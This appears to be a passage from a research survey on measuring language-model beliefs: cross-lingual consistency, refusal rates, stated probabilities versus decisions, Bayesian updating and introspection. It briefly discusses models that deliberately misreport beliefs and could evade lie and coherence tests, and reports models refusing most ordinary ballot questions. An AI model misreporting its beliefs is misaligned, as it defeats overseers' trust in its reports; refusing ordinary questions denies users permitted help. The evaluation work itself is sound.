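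Refusals affect the yes rates too. The 82% yes rate for Romansh is based on about 28 answers and would fall to about 48% if refusals counted as no. That is still far above Mistral's 17% in German, so refusals alone do not explain the difference between the languages.

A model's refusal rate can depend on the language and the amount of information it is given. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that Barmettler had to exclude, refused 98% of the short German questions, but only 13% when given the full booklet. It refused 54% in Romansh. Grok refused more often when given longer texts in French or German. If we treat refusals as missing data, we assume that the model would have answered the refused questions much as it answered the others, but it may well refuse the questions on which its answers would have differed. Evaluators should therefore report the refusal rate next to the consistency score, and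 give the score both with refusals left out and with refusals counted as mismatches.

### Why a different questionnaire gave different politics

Barmettler also gave models a questionnaire of 75 policy questions that 184 members of the National Council had answered. It came from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. The eight models tended to agree less with parties further to the right, with an average correlation of −0.77 between agreement with a party and how far right it stood. On the ballot proposals, the average correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the ballots.

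Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but reject specific bills once the trade-offs are clear. A tendency to vote no can also look like a political view. Suppose a left-wing party recommends yes on eight of ten proposals and a centrist party on five. A model that always votes no will agree with the left-wing party twice and the centrist party five times, so it will look centrist even though it has no opinion about any proposal. Grok and Mistral came close to always voting no in German. Grok voted no on 91% of progressive proposals and 94% of conservative ones, and Mistral on 78% and 88%.

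This cannot be the main explanation for GPT-5.4 and Claude, which voted yes about half the time. They may still have been repeating remembered results. Barmettler argues that remembering results would not determine which party a model agrees with, but if the centre parties' recommendations usually win, a model that repeated the results would appear centrist. The trade-off explanation also has a weakness, because the main ballot test used only short summaries, whereas the Smartvote questions came with arguments for and against.

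The change shows that an evaluator can't infer a general attitude such as "left-wing" from one type of question. An evaluator who treats political leaning as a latent variable needs to show that answers to both types of question depend on it, and in this study they apparently did not. The models may still have been consistent, because the questionnaire and the ballots asked about different proposals, and people can support climate protection in general while opposing a particular climate law.

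### Missing beliefs and failures to express them

Factual questions have known answers, so researchers can ask why a model's replies differ between languages. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight open models 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English and seven other languages. The models had 3 to 70 billion weights, and most were small by current standards. Ahmad and colleagues scored each claim by how strongly the model favoured "true" over "false" as its next word, and also trained probes on activations from earlier layers, before the model produced its verdict.

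They measured both with the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| | Probe | Model's own verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.935 | 0.870 | 0.066 |
| Average of the other languages | 0.910 | 0.823 | 0.086 |

The models' verdicts score 0.046 lower outside English. Of this drop, 0.026 arises because the activations carry less information about truth, since even the probe does worse, and 0.021 arises because the models use less of the information that is there. (The two parts don't add up exactly because the published figures are rounded.) In the most extreme case, the smallest Llama model scored 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing, while the probe scored 0.871.

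Ahmad and colleagues then tried to fix the second problem without retraining the models. It is as if the part of a model that produces the verdict registers only how far east a claim lies. True claims lie east and false ones west in English, but they lie north and south in Arabic, so the verdict can't separate the Arabic claims unless they are rotated by a quarter turn. The method finds the rotation that brings the activations for a set of Arabic claims as close as possible to those for the same claims in English, then shifts their average to the English average. A rotation and a shift preserve all the distances between claims, so they can't add information about which claims are true.

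After the correction, the small Llama model scored 0.841 in Arabic. Across all models and languages, the correction closed about three quarters of the gap with English. When Ahmad and colleagues scrambled the pairing of claims before fitting the rotation, performance fell well below that of the unmodified models, so the correction depended on matching the right claims. The researchers used truth labels to choose which layers to correct, but not to fit the rotations.

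In Arabic, the Llama model is better described as having encoded the right answers in a form it could not use for this task than as having believed them but been unable to say them. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, information counts as a belief only if the model relies on it, and the unmodified model did not rely on this information when giving its verdict. Its planning or its answers to other Arabic questions might have depended on the information, but the study tested only verdicts. An inconsistent answer is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant information, and finding that information with a probe does little to show that the model believes it.

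The explanation also differs between models. The largest Llama model's verdicts were only 0.014 worse outside English. A 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.642 in Arabic and only 0.658 after the correction, so most of its problem there must have had another cause.

When a model answers a question differently in two languages, both answers can be right. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, studied questions that can have several correct answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. Four models answered the questions repeatedly in six languages. The distributions of answers differed most across languages for people's occupations and cities of origin, and least for capitals, where there is usually only one correct answer. Manev then asked Gemma 3 12B questions in English and told it to adopt the perspective of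 someone from the target culture. In eight of nine comparisons, its English answers moved closer to those it gave in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

Gemma could evidently produce the other language's answer in English, so the prompt's language partly determined which of several available answers it gave. If a model's English answer is that someone is American and its Bulgarian answer is that the same person is Bulgarian, an evaluator should check whether the person has both nationalities before concluding that the answers contradict each other.

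### Separating consistency from accuracy

A model that always gave the right answer would automatically be consistent. When a more accurate model is also more consistent, we can't tell whether its beliefs are better organised or it simply knows more. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, have a method for separating the two. They compare the answers to one question in two languages and sort each pair by whether both answers are right, only one is, or neither is. Then they calculate how consistent a new method would be if it changed only how often each kind of pair occurred:

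expected consistency = Σ *P*(answers agree | kind of pair, old method) × *P*(kind of pair | new method).

An invented example shows how this works.

| Kind of pair | Share under the old method | How often such pairs agree under the old method | Share under the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| One right | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 40% | 20% |

Under the old method, 52% of pairs agree, made up of 40% in which both answers are right and 12% in which both are wrong but match. If the new method improved accuracy but wrong answers still matched at the old rate, we would expect 60% + 8% = 68% of pairs to agree. If 74% actually agree, accuracy cannot explain the other six points. Since pairs with two right answers always agree and pairs with only one never do, the extra agreement must come from pairs with two wrong answers, which now agree 70% of the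 time instead of 40%.

On factual questions in 13 languages, models that answered directly gave consistent answers in 49.8% of pairs. Consistency rose to 74.1% with a new method, in which the model worked on each question in all 13 languages and the most common answer was used. The gain in accuracy alone would predict a rise to 68.1%, so it explains about three quarters of the improvement.

Matching wrong answers across languages can be better evidence of a single underlying belief than matching right answers, because a model may have learned the right answer separately in each language. If a model gives the same unusual wrong date for a bridge's opening in French and in English, it more plausibly holds one mistaken belief, although a mistake that is common on the web would also produce this match.

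In this experiment, though, the procedure itself probably produced some of the extra agreement. The model worked through each question in the same 13 languages and took the same kind of vote, whether the question was in French or Hindi, so the two final answers were far from independent. Another method let the model choose one language to work in, and its consistency was 4.3 points higher than accuracy predicted. But the model can choose the same language for both versions of a question, which also makes the answers less independent. When the model reasoned only in the language of the question, which keeps the answers more separate, consistency was only 1.7 points higher than predicted.

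The method needs questions with known answers, so it doesn't work for Swiss ballots or reports of a model's preferences. For those, the observed agreement can be compared with the agreement that independent answers would produce, as in Grok's case. This corrects for a fixed habit but not for shared knowledge.

### Changed assumptions and arguments

A model that gives the same answer in different languages may still change it when the surrounding conversation changes. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a framework called P-StaT, which draws on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a rational believer's established beliefs should survive small, reasonable changes in the evidence. Dies and colleagues first recorded which true statements a model accepted, such as "The city of Surat is located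 in India." Then they changed what the model was supposed to assume and counted how many of these statements it no longer accepted, calling each such change a retraction.

The new assumptions came from statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some were about well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean, and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." In the test of behaviour, the researchers placed 100 such statements before the question and asked the model whether the original statement was true, false or neither. Across 16 open models and three subject areas, statements with invented names caused retraction rates of up to 36.3%, while familiar fiction caused substantially fewer retractions.

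The invented statements about Norminsk have no bearing on where Surat is, so a model with stable beliefs should not have changed its answer. But a model that switched to "neither true nor false" may have taken the statements as a sign that the questions concerned an imaginary world. In that case it misread the task, and its belief about Surat may not have changed. One way to check would be to state that the question concerns the real world and see whether the model still retracts its answer. Asking again without the statements would not settle the matter, because that would change the context again.

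Dies and colleagues also report retractions of up to 32.7% when they used probes. They retrained the probe with the invented statements labelled as true, without changing the model's context, and then counted the true statements that the probe no longer classified as true. The result shows that the boundary between true and invented statements is hard for a probe to place, so probe readings depend on how researchers label unfamiliar cases. It does not show that the model gave up a belief, because the model's activations for those statements stayed the same.

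A model's reported beliefs should change in response to good reasons, but not to changes of wording. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that a bridge is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. A user then points out a fact that is four times as likely if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe. The odds should fall to 1 to 1 and the credence to 0.5. If the user repeats the same fact more insistently, the credence should stay at 0.5 because the repetition adds no evidence. If the credence instead falls to 0.2, the model is yielding to pressure, even though it was right to change its answer the first time.

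A model may keep its position because its view is well supported or because it failed to take in the arguments it was given, and counting how often it does so cannot distinguish the two. Barmettler cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which models under pressure from arguments kept their original political stance on up to 95% of topics. In Barmettler's own study, models gave the same vote on 81% to 96% of proposals whether they saw a summary, more background or the full booklet with arguments on both sides. Balanced arguments need not change anyone's mind, so this stability is not a fault. Grok changed the most, from 6% yes votes with the summary to 25% with the full text, though it refused to answer some of the longer versions.

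A more informative test would give a model strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion, matched in length and tone. If the model changes its answer equally often for both, the user's insistence probably matters more than the reasons. If it never changes its answer, the stability is uninformative because the answer doesn't depend on how good the arguments are.

### When training rewards consistency

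Developers can train a model to agree with itself. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, start from the idea that a model should answer an English question just as if someone had translated the question into French, got an answer there and translated it back. Their training moves the model towards a compromise between the languages. For a question asked in English, the ideal result is

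*P*new(answer) ∝ *P*English(answer) × *P*French(translated answer)^*β*,

where *β* sets how much influence French has. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.4 in French. With *β* = 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for "yes" and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "no", so the new probability of "yes" is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, in both languages.

The formula also affects questions that the model already answers the same way in both languages. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 in each language, the new probability is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. This increase doesn't reflect any new information about the question, so anyone who uses these probabilities to measure credence would need to correct for it.

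In one experiment, Liu and colleagues took a model that was much less accurate in Swahili than in English, trained it on both languages, and varied which language had more influence. They measured consistency by how similarly the model ranked the possible answers in the two languages.

| Language with more influence | Consistency (49.37 before training) | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
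|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.21 | −4.80 points | +2.29 points |
| Swahili | 59.50 | −11.74 points | +0.18 points |
| English | 56.59 | about the same | +4.24 points |

Consistency was highest where English accuracy fell the most. The model had become more consistent partly by getting more English answers wrong, so greater consistency does not guarantee that a model's answers, or its beliefs, have improved. Liu and colleagues also warn that such training could erase legitimate differences between cultures. For example, "the left" is a sensible answer to someone who asks in Japanese which side of the road to drive on, but a bad one for most people who ask in French.

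Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, reward agreement more directly. Their model translates an English mathematics problem into ten other languages and answers it many times in each. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its share of all answers across the languages, calculated without using the correct solution. An answer with a 90% share gets about −0.11, and one with a 10% share gets −2.30.

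Accuracy improved anyway, rising from 55.2% to 76.9% on average for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. This makes sense for mathematics, where mistakes lead to many different answers but correct solutions all reach the same number. If most of the model's answers to a question shared an error, the same reward would reinforce it. The answers also became less varied during training, so a researcher who estimated credence by counting repeated answers would measure higher confidence. Some of that increase was justified, since the model was right more often.

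Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of belief once training has rewarded consistency. Suppose that before such training, a model gives matching answers in several languages 90% of the time when it has a belief about the question and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Matching answers then multiply the odds that it has a belief by 4.5. If training raises these figures to 95% and 80%, the factor drops to about 1.2.

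Testing a model on subjects its training didn't cover would not rule out training as the cause of its consistent answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on 390 microeconomics questions, its consistency also rose by about 11 points on subjects such as anatomy and mathematics. They suggest that developers could use the same method to make answers consistent across paraphrases. That would make consistency across paraphrases weaker evidence of belief too.

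However, the training might work by replacing the model's several disconnected beliefs with a single one. A model that learns to draw on one store of facts in every language would earn the reward, but so would one that learns to imitate its English answers. To tell these apart, researchers need tests that the reward did not cover. They could tell the model in Swahili that an inspector has found a crack in a bridge, then ask in English, in the same conversation, whether lorries should cross. They could also test whether it combines facts learned in different languages. Running the same tests on the model from before this training would show whether the training changed more than how well its answers match. Outside researchers can make this comparison only if the developer discloses that it rewarded consistency and provides the earlier version.

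## Whether reported beliefs predict what models do

Training can make a model give the same answer in every language without changing how it acts on that answer. A reported belief is a more useful measurement if it also predicts the model's decisions if, for example, a model that says a bridge is probably safe usually sends lorries across it. Decisions can also reveal a credence without any report. Wilder cites Savage's theorem, which shows that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it were maximising its expected benefit under some set of probabilities, which we can call its beliefs. Neither people nor models are fully coherent, so researchers ask how much a model's reported beliefs help predict what it does.

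### Inferring one belief from 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile, including details such as age and any history of diabetes, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The social domain uses transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the scientific domain, the model reads about a survey experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

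Of the 16 questions about each case, three ask how likely the event is, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One of these is simple, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 form four triplets. The questions in a triplet describe the same choice in different ways, as in this example:

| Version | What the model reads |
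|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
| Costs | Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient |

Let *p* be the model's credence that the patient has the disease. The bet has an expected gain of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. In the version with costs, the expected cost is 2*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening is better above the same threshold. A model with a credence of 0.4 should therefore say yes to all three questions, and one with a credence of 0.25 should say no to all three. The other triplets replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

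In Smolin and Wilder's latent-variable model, all 16 answers depend on the degree of belief *z* and are otherwise independent. The stated probabilities average to *z*, and the chance of a yes on each decision rises with *z*, more sharply when *β* is larger. Suppose two models have *z* = 0.4 for a patient, and both become more likely to accept a bet than decline it once *z* passes 1/3. The model with *β* = 1 accepts the bet 57% of the time, and the one with *β* = 5 accepts it 81% of the time. In the experiment, the weaker models' decisions depended only loosely on *z*, while the stronger models came closer to switching sharply at a threshold.

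The researchers estimated the settings for each question from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

### How well one number predicts the rest

They scored the predictions by concordance. Among pairs of patients to whom a model gave different answers, such as screening one but not the other, concordance is the share that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower.

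The predictions barely changed when Smolin and Wilder allowed two hidden variables instead of one. A second variable could matter if a model's answers depend both on how ill a patient seems and on how cautious the model is about patients of that kind.

They also used the equation to predict answers to kinds of questions they had not fitted it to. For instance, they fitted it to thresholds and costs in two domains and predicted bets in the third. For the most capable models, these predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. This counts against the idea that the models had a separate habit for each kind of question, because a habit for voting in Werewolf would help little in predicting bets on survey experiments.

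The most useful practical result is that asking one of the best models for a single probability is nearly as informative as asking it 15 different questions, at least for decisions like these. The stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the improvement over guessing that the model's other answers achieved together. Guessing has a concordance of 0.50. If the other answers together reached 0.90 and the stated probability alone reached 0.87, for example, the stated probability would achieve 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the improvement. A single stated probability was a much poorer summary of a weak model's belief.

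Weaker models also showed framing effects, which were largely absent in the strongest models. The weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another version of the problem. At *z* = 0.4, such a model might screen a patient but refuse the matching bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities, so the models' figures may form only an ordinal scale.

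One reason for caution is that every question told the model to give its reasoning first. Given the phrase "at least 33.3%", the model could write down an estimate and compare the two numbers. This makes agreement between beliefs and decisions easier to achieve than in a long task where nobody mentions probabilities. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that they tested only single decisions.

### Whether the belief belongs to the weights or to one conversation

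A model's wording is partly random, so its reasoning about the same patient may differ between conversations. Smolin and Wilder measured the effect of this randomness using 30 cases per domain and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case without having to give a probability. The researchers then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 answers per case.

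About half of the variance among the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, if the 25 answers for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average answers for each piece of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so would the answers that continue the same piece.

The weights and the patient were the same for all 25 answers, so the weights alone cannot account for the differences. If one line of reasoning leads to about 20% and another to about 35%, the weights produce a tendency to end up in a certain range rather than a single credence about that patient, and the model reaches a specific credence within that range in each conversation. The weights still matter a great deal. In another experiment, answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another,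 though answers that shared the same reasoning generally predicted each other better.

This favours attributing a credence about a particular case to one conversation, as Beckmann and Butlin do with their virtual instance, and the general tendency to the weights. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to settle the matter. Their figure of one half is a share of the variance, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are. Neither of the two models was among the strongest in the study.

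The experiment also suggests a way to find out what a model believed when it made a decision. An evaluator can copy the conversation just before the decision, then ask for a probability in one copy and let the model decide in the other. If the evaluator asked in a new conversation instead, the model might reason its way to a different probability than it would have given at the time of the decision. Asking in the same conversation before the decision could lead the model to adjust its decision to fit its answer.

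Answering a question can change a model's belief, even within one conversation. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in context. The models' probabilities drifted during the early answers, whereas a coherent believer should not expect its probabilities to move in any particular direction.

### When decisions reveal more than the report

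*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, devised by Wilder and Yamin, in which a reported belief must sum up all of a model's information about a case. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in half of them. If the 30% estimate sums up everything the model knows about these patients, the disease should be equally common in both halves. If 40% of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 20% of the others do, the model's decisions drew on information that its estimate didn't reflect.

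The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of task, model and reasoning level, the model's decisions contained information about the true diagnosis beyond its stated probability. To measure how much, the researchers predicted the diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the model's decision and recorded how far the squared error fell. The average fall was 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek and 15.2% for Llama.

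These gaps don't necessarily mean that the models concealed anything. A model that rounds to the nearest ten will say "30%" whether its credence is 0.26 or 0.34, and its decision may depend on the difference. The team also asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests that a model could reach a different credence in each. The decision would then contain information that the report lacked, even if the model was perfectly coherent within each conversation. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the test with a belief inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions of capable models added little information.

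Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the evidence was compatible with no shift at some steps. Llama's decisions about fever in children did not shift in a consistent direction.

Both tests are needed. A model that stated random probabilities and made random diagnoses would pass the test for extra information, since its decisions would reveal nothing about the patients. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour on those cases is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. But they describe passing both as closer to failing to falsify the report than to proving it, because a sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

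### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reported much larger gaps. They asked seven models for the probability of future events, then asked them to bet on the same events at prediction-market prices. A model that gives an event a probability of 60% should bet against it if the market price implies 75%, because by the model's own estimate the price is too high. No model bet in line with its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs.

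The models saw the market price only when they placed their bets, but learning from it sensibly can't explain the wrong-way bets. A model that moves halfway from 60% to the market's 75% ends up at 67.5%, which is still below the price, so it should make a smaller bet on the same side. More plausibly, the models formed a new estimate when they bet, or followed some rule about prices instead.

Pal and colleagues first checked that the models understood betting. With a fair coin and a market price of 25% or 75% for heads, most models bet on the correct side. However, the correct side was always the one with the lower market price, so a model that always picked that side would also have passed. The models' choice of side was also stable when the instructions for sizing the bet changed, so whatever guided the bets was fairly consistent, even though the stated probabilities did not capture it.

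The gap was smaller in their other two experiments. In one, models could look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. Most searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and it was absent for some combinations of model and method. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong. On a scale where 1 means that a model always defends its more confident answers at least as often as its less confident ones, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

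Models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy were hardly more likely to act on it, with an average correlation of 0.17. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a model's accurate confidence that the model acts on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models stated useful confidence levels but kept answering even when mistakes carried a heavy penalty. They would have lost less by declining to answer whenever their stated confidence was low. In that case the problem is how the models decide, and their reports may still be good measurements.

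### Whether beliefs follow the evidence

Bayes' theorem determines how a credence should change with new evidence, so it offers another test of coherence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, applied it to base models with up to about 15 billion weights. In one example, the text says "I prefer reading social observers" and continues with "My favourite author is". The researchers compared the probability of "Jane Austen" with that of "William Shakespeare" before and after adding the sentence about social observers. They also measured how likely the model found that sentence for a fan of each author. By Bayes' theorem,

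change in log odds = ln( *P*(evidence | Austen) / *P*(evidence | Shakespeare) ).

Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the actual and expected changes rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen model. But every model changed its probabilities too little. For the largest Qwen model, the actual change was on average about 0.48 times the expected one, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 would multiply them by only about 3. The correlation can be high even when the changes are too small, because it depends only on how closely they are in proportion to the expected ones.

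This shows that larger models predict text more coherently, but the "my" refers to an imaginary reader, and the models neither reported nor acted on a belief. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether such probabilities reflect the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others followed what looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. For example, a model might give a patient a 20% probability of having a disease and report that a symptom is three times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the symptom should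 raise the model's probability to 43%. But if the symptom is really only 1.5 times as likely, the correct answer is 27%, and a model that outputs 30% is closer to the truth because it ignored its own figure. Its stated belief about the patient may be a good measurement even though its stated belief about the symptom is not.

Models follow Bayes' theorem much more closely when they reason before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models without reasoning generally violated the theorem. Modern reasoning models calculated exactly the right probabilities in problems that had an exact solution, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated the answers to problems without an exact solution. However, working through Bayes' theorem in writing only shows that a model can do the calculation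 when a problem calls for it. The model may not revise its beliefs this way when someone mentions new evidence, such as a cracked beam, in the middle of a long conversation.

Coherence of this kind also doesn't guarantee that reports match decisions. Yamin and colleagues checked whether the probability a model gave for a patient equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave when told a further detail. If half of such patients smoke, and the model gives 40% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, it should give 30% when it isn't told whether the patient smokes. Models typically deviated from this average by more than a simple statistical program did, including models whose decisions agreed well with their reports.

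### Whether the studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a belief and as a failure.

| Study | Where the belief comes from | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | a pattern across many answers | some answers don't help to predict the others |
| Yamin and colleagues | one stated probability | decisions reveal something that the number leaves out |
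| Pal and colleagues | a stated probability, token probabilities or repeated answers | an action goes against the belief |
| Chen and colleagues | probabilities before and after evidence | the change departs from Bayes' theorem |
| Imran and colleagues | token probabilities in base models | changes are out of proportion to the evidence |

A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, a model that accepts a bet only if its credence is at least 20 points above the price would have a concordance of 1, because its bets follow perfectly from its credence. But if it always has to bet on one side or the other, it will bet against any event it considers more likely than the market does, but by less than 20 points. Pal and colleagues would count each of those bets as inconsistent.

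The two studies also tested different models. The newest model Pal and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Smolin and Wilder's strongest was GPT-5.6 Terra. Both studies found that more capable models tended to be more consistent, although the link was weaker in the older study. The strong results therefore probably reflect progress in the models as well as easier tests. To measure how much each contributed, researchers would need to run current models on the prediction markets and show them the price in both conversations.

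The setting in which models are asked about their beliefs also matters. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) tested models at a game with hidden information. Questions about isolated positions overstated how well two players did during actual games by 28.4 and 41.2 points. The paper warns that the same problem could affect any test that asks for beliefs outside the activity they are meant to explain.

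*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems with a known correct probability to split the loss from a bad decision into a part that comes from the stated belief and a part that comes from failing to act on it. In the earlier patient example, a missed case carries a loss of 2 and an unnecessary screening a loss of 1. If the correct probability is 0.30, the expected loss is 0.70 with screening and 0.60 without it, so the model should not screen.

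| Model states | Model decides | Loss from the belief | Loss from not acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | to screen | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | to screen | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | not to screen | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The negative number in the bottom row means the decision was better than the report would justify. Sun and colleagues note that this can happen when a model uses one belief to decide and reports another.

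In their tests, GPT-5.5 made no errors on simple problems with medium reasoning, but it often failed to act on its stated beliefs with reasoning turned off. Without reasoning, it chose the right action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the researchers told it the probability. The same model can therefore look coherent or incoherent in different studies depending only on its reasoning setting.

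### What a test for lying has to assume

A model that says a dangerous bridge is safe may be lying or mistaken, depending on what it believes. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, aims to separate honesty from accuracy. Smolin and Wilder point out that it explicitly assumes models have beliefs that researchers can elicit and use to judge whether a statement is a lie. Such a test has to compare what a model says when it has a reason to mislead with what it says when it has none. It treats the second answer as the model's belief, so if that answer doesn't match what the model believes, the test can misjudge whether the model lied.

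Suppose a model only says what it believes at the time, and it is asked whether a bridge is safe in a borderline case. It concludes that the bridge is safe in 80% of conversations and unsafe in the other 20%. Two separate conversations will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and the test would count the honest model as lying that often. Evaluators can correct for this by measuring how often two neutral conversations disagree and treating only the additional disagreement under pressure as evidence of lying. They can also leave out cases in which the neutral answers vary.

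A model that also misreports its belief in the neutral conversation is harder to catch. Smolin and Wilder's method suggests a partial check, since they could infer a belief from 13 decisions without using the model's probability reports. If the decisions point to a different belief than the neutral answer does, the decisions are probably better evidence. This check would miss a model that also chose its decisions to fit the lie.

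### What predictive success supports

For the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's three domains, the results support the latent-state claim. One variable accounts for their stated probabilities, screening decisions and bets, even on kinds of questions that were not used to fit it. For weaker models, the results support a looser claim, that the variable ranks cases but the stated probabilities need correcting. Where bets contradict reports, as in the prediction markets, an evaluator should claim only that the model tends to act differently from what it reports.

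None of this establishes the representation claim, because several mechanisms could together produce the pattern that *z* summarises. When a patient's profile mentions diabetes and high blood pressure, one mechanism might raise the stated probability while another makes screening more likely, so their outputs would rise and fall together. The branching experiment counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because answers about the same patient agreed better when they shared the same reasoning. But the written reasoning itself might be the common cause. If it describes the patient's risk as low, each answer can draw on that description.

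In training experiments by Sun and colleagues, a model rewarded only for good decisions made better decisions without a corresponding improvement in its stated beliefs. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to choose the right action without forming a belief. Rewarding accurate beliefs alone did not necessarily improve decisions. Rewarding both together could improve both, but the gains depended on using the same question format in training and testing. A model's reports and decisions may therefore agree because a developer trained the model to make them agree on one kind of question.

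Predictive success gives researchers a specific pattern to look for in the activations. They can use probes to look for one that rises and falls with *z* from patient to patient, and steering to test whether changing it shifts the stated probability, the screening decision and the bet together. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies part of this approach to games, calculating Imran and colleagues' measure of Bayesian coherence both for what a model says about its opponent and for what a probe reads from its activations.

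## Whether reports are caused by the states they describe

A model's reports and decisions can agree only because a developer trained both. In that case, a change in the underlying state might not change the report. On Borsboom's causal account of validity, a report measures a state only if differences in the state produce differences in the report. Researchers call such a report grounded. They disagree about what else introspection requires, but they can now test for grounding directly.

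### Competing definitions of introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes an undemanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The paper contrasts two answers from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini's account of writing a short poem about elephants described picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no means of reading aloud, and the best explanation is that it was imitating how people describe writing poems. In the second, Gemini estimated that its temperature setting was low, based on how consistent and focused its recent answers had been. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had shaped those answers, which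 in turn shaped the estimate.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a state can cause an accurate report of itself without introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The fever causes the person to report it correctly, but the person hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access: the model must learn about its states by a process more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. A model that guesses its sampling temperature from its own text doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone reading the text can do the same. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* sets a similar condition, with another model as the outsider. Li also wants the causation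 to run both ways, so that training a model to say that it ignores users' suggestions when diagnosing patients would make it ignore them.

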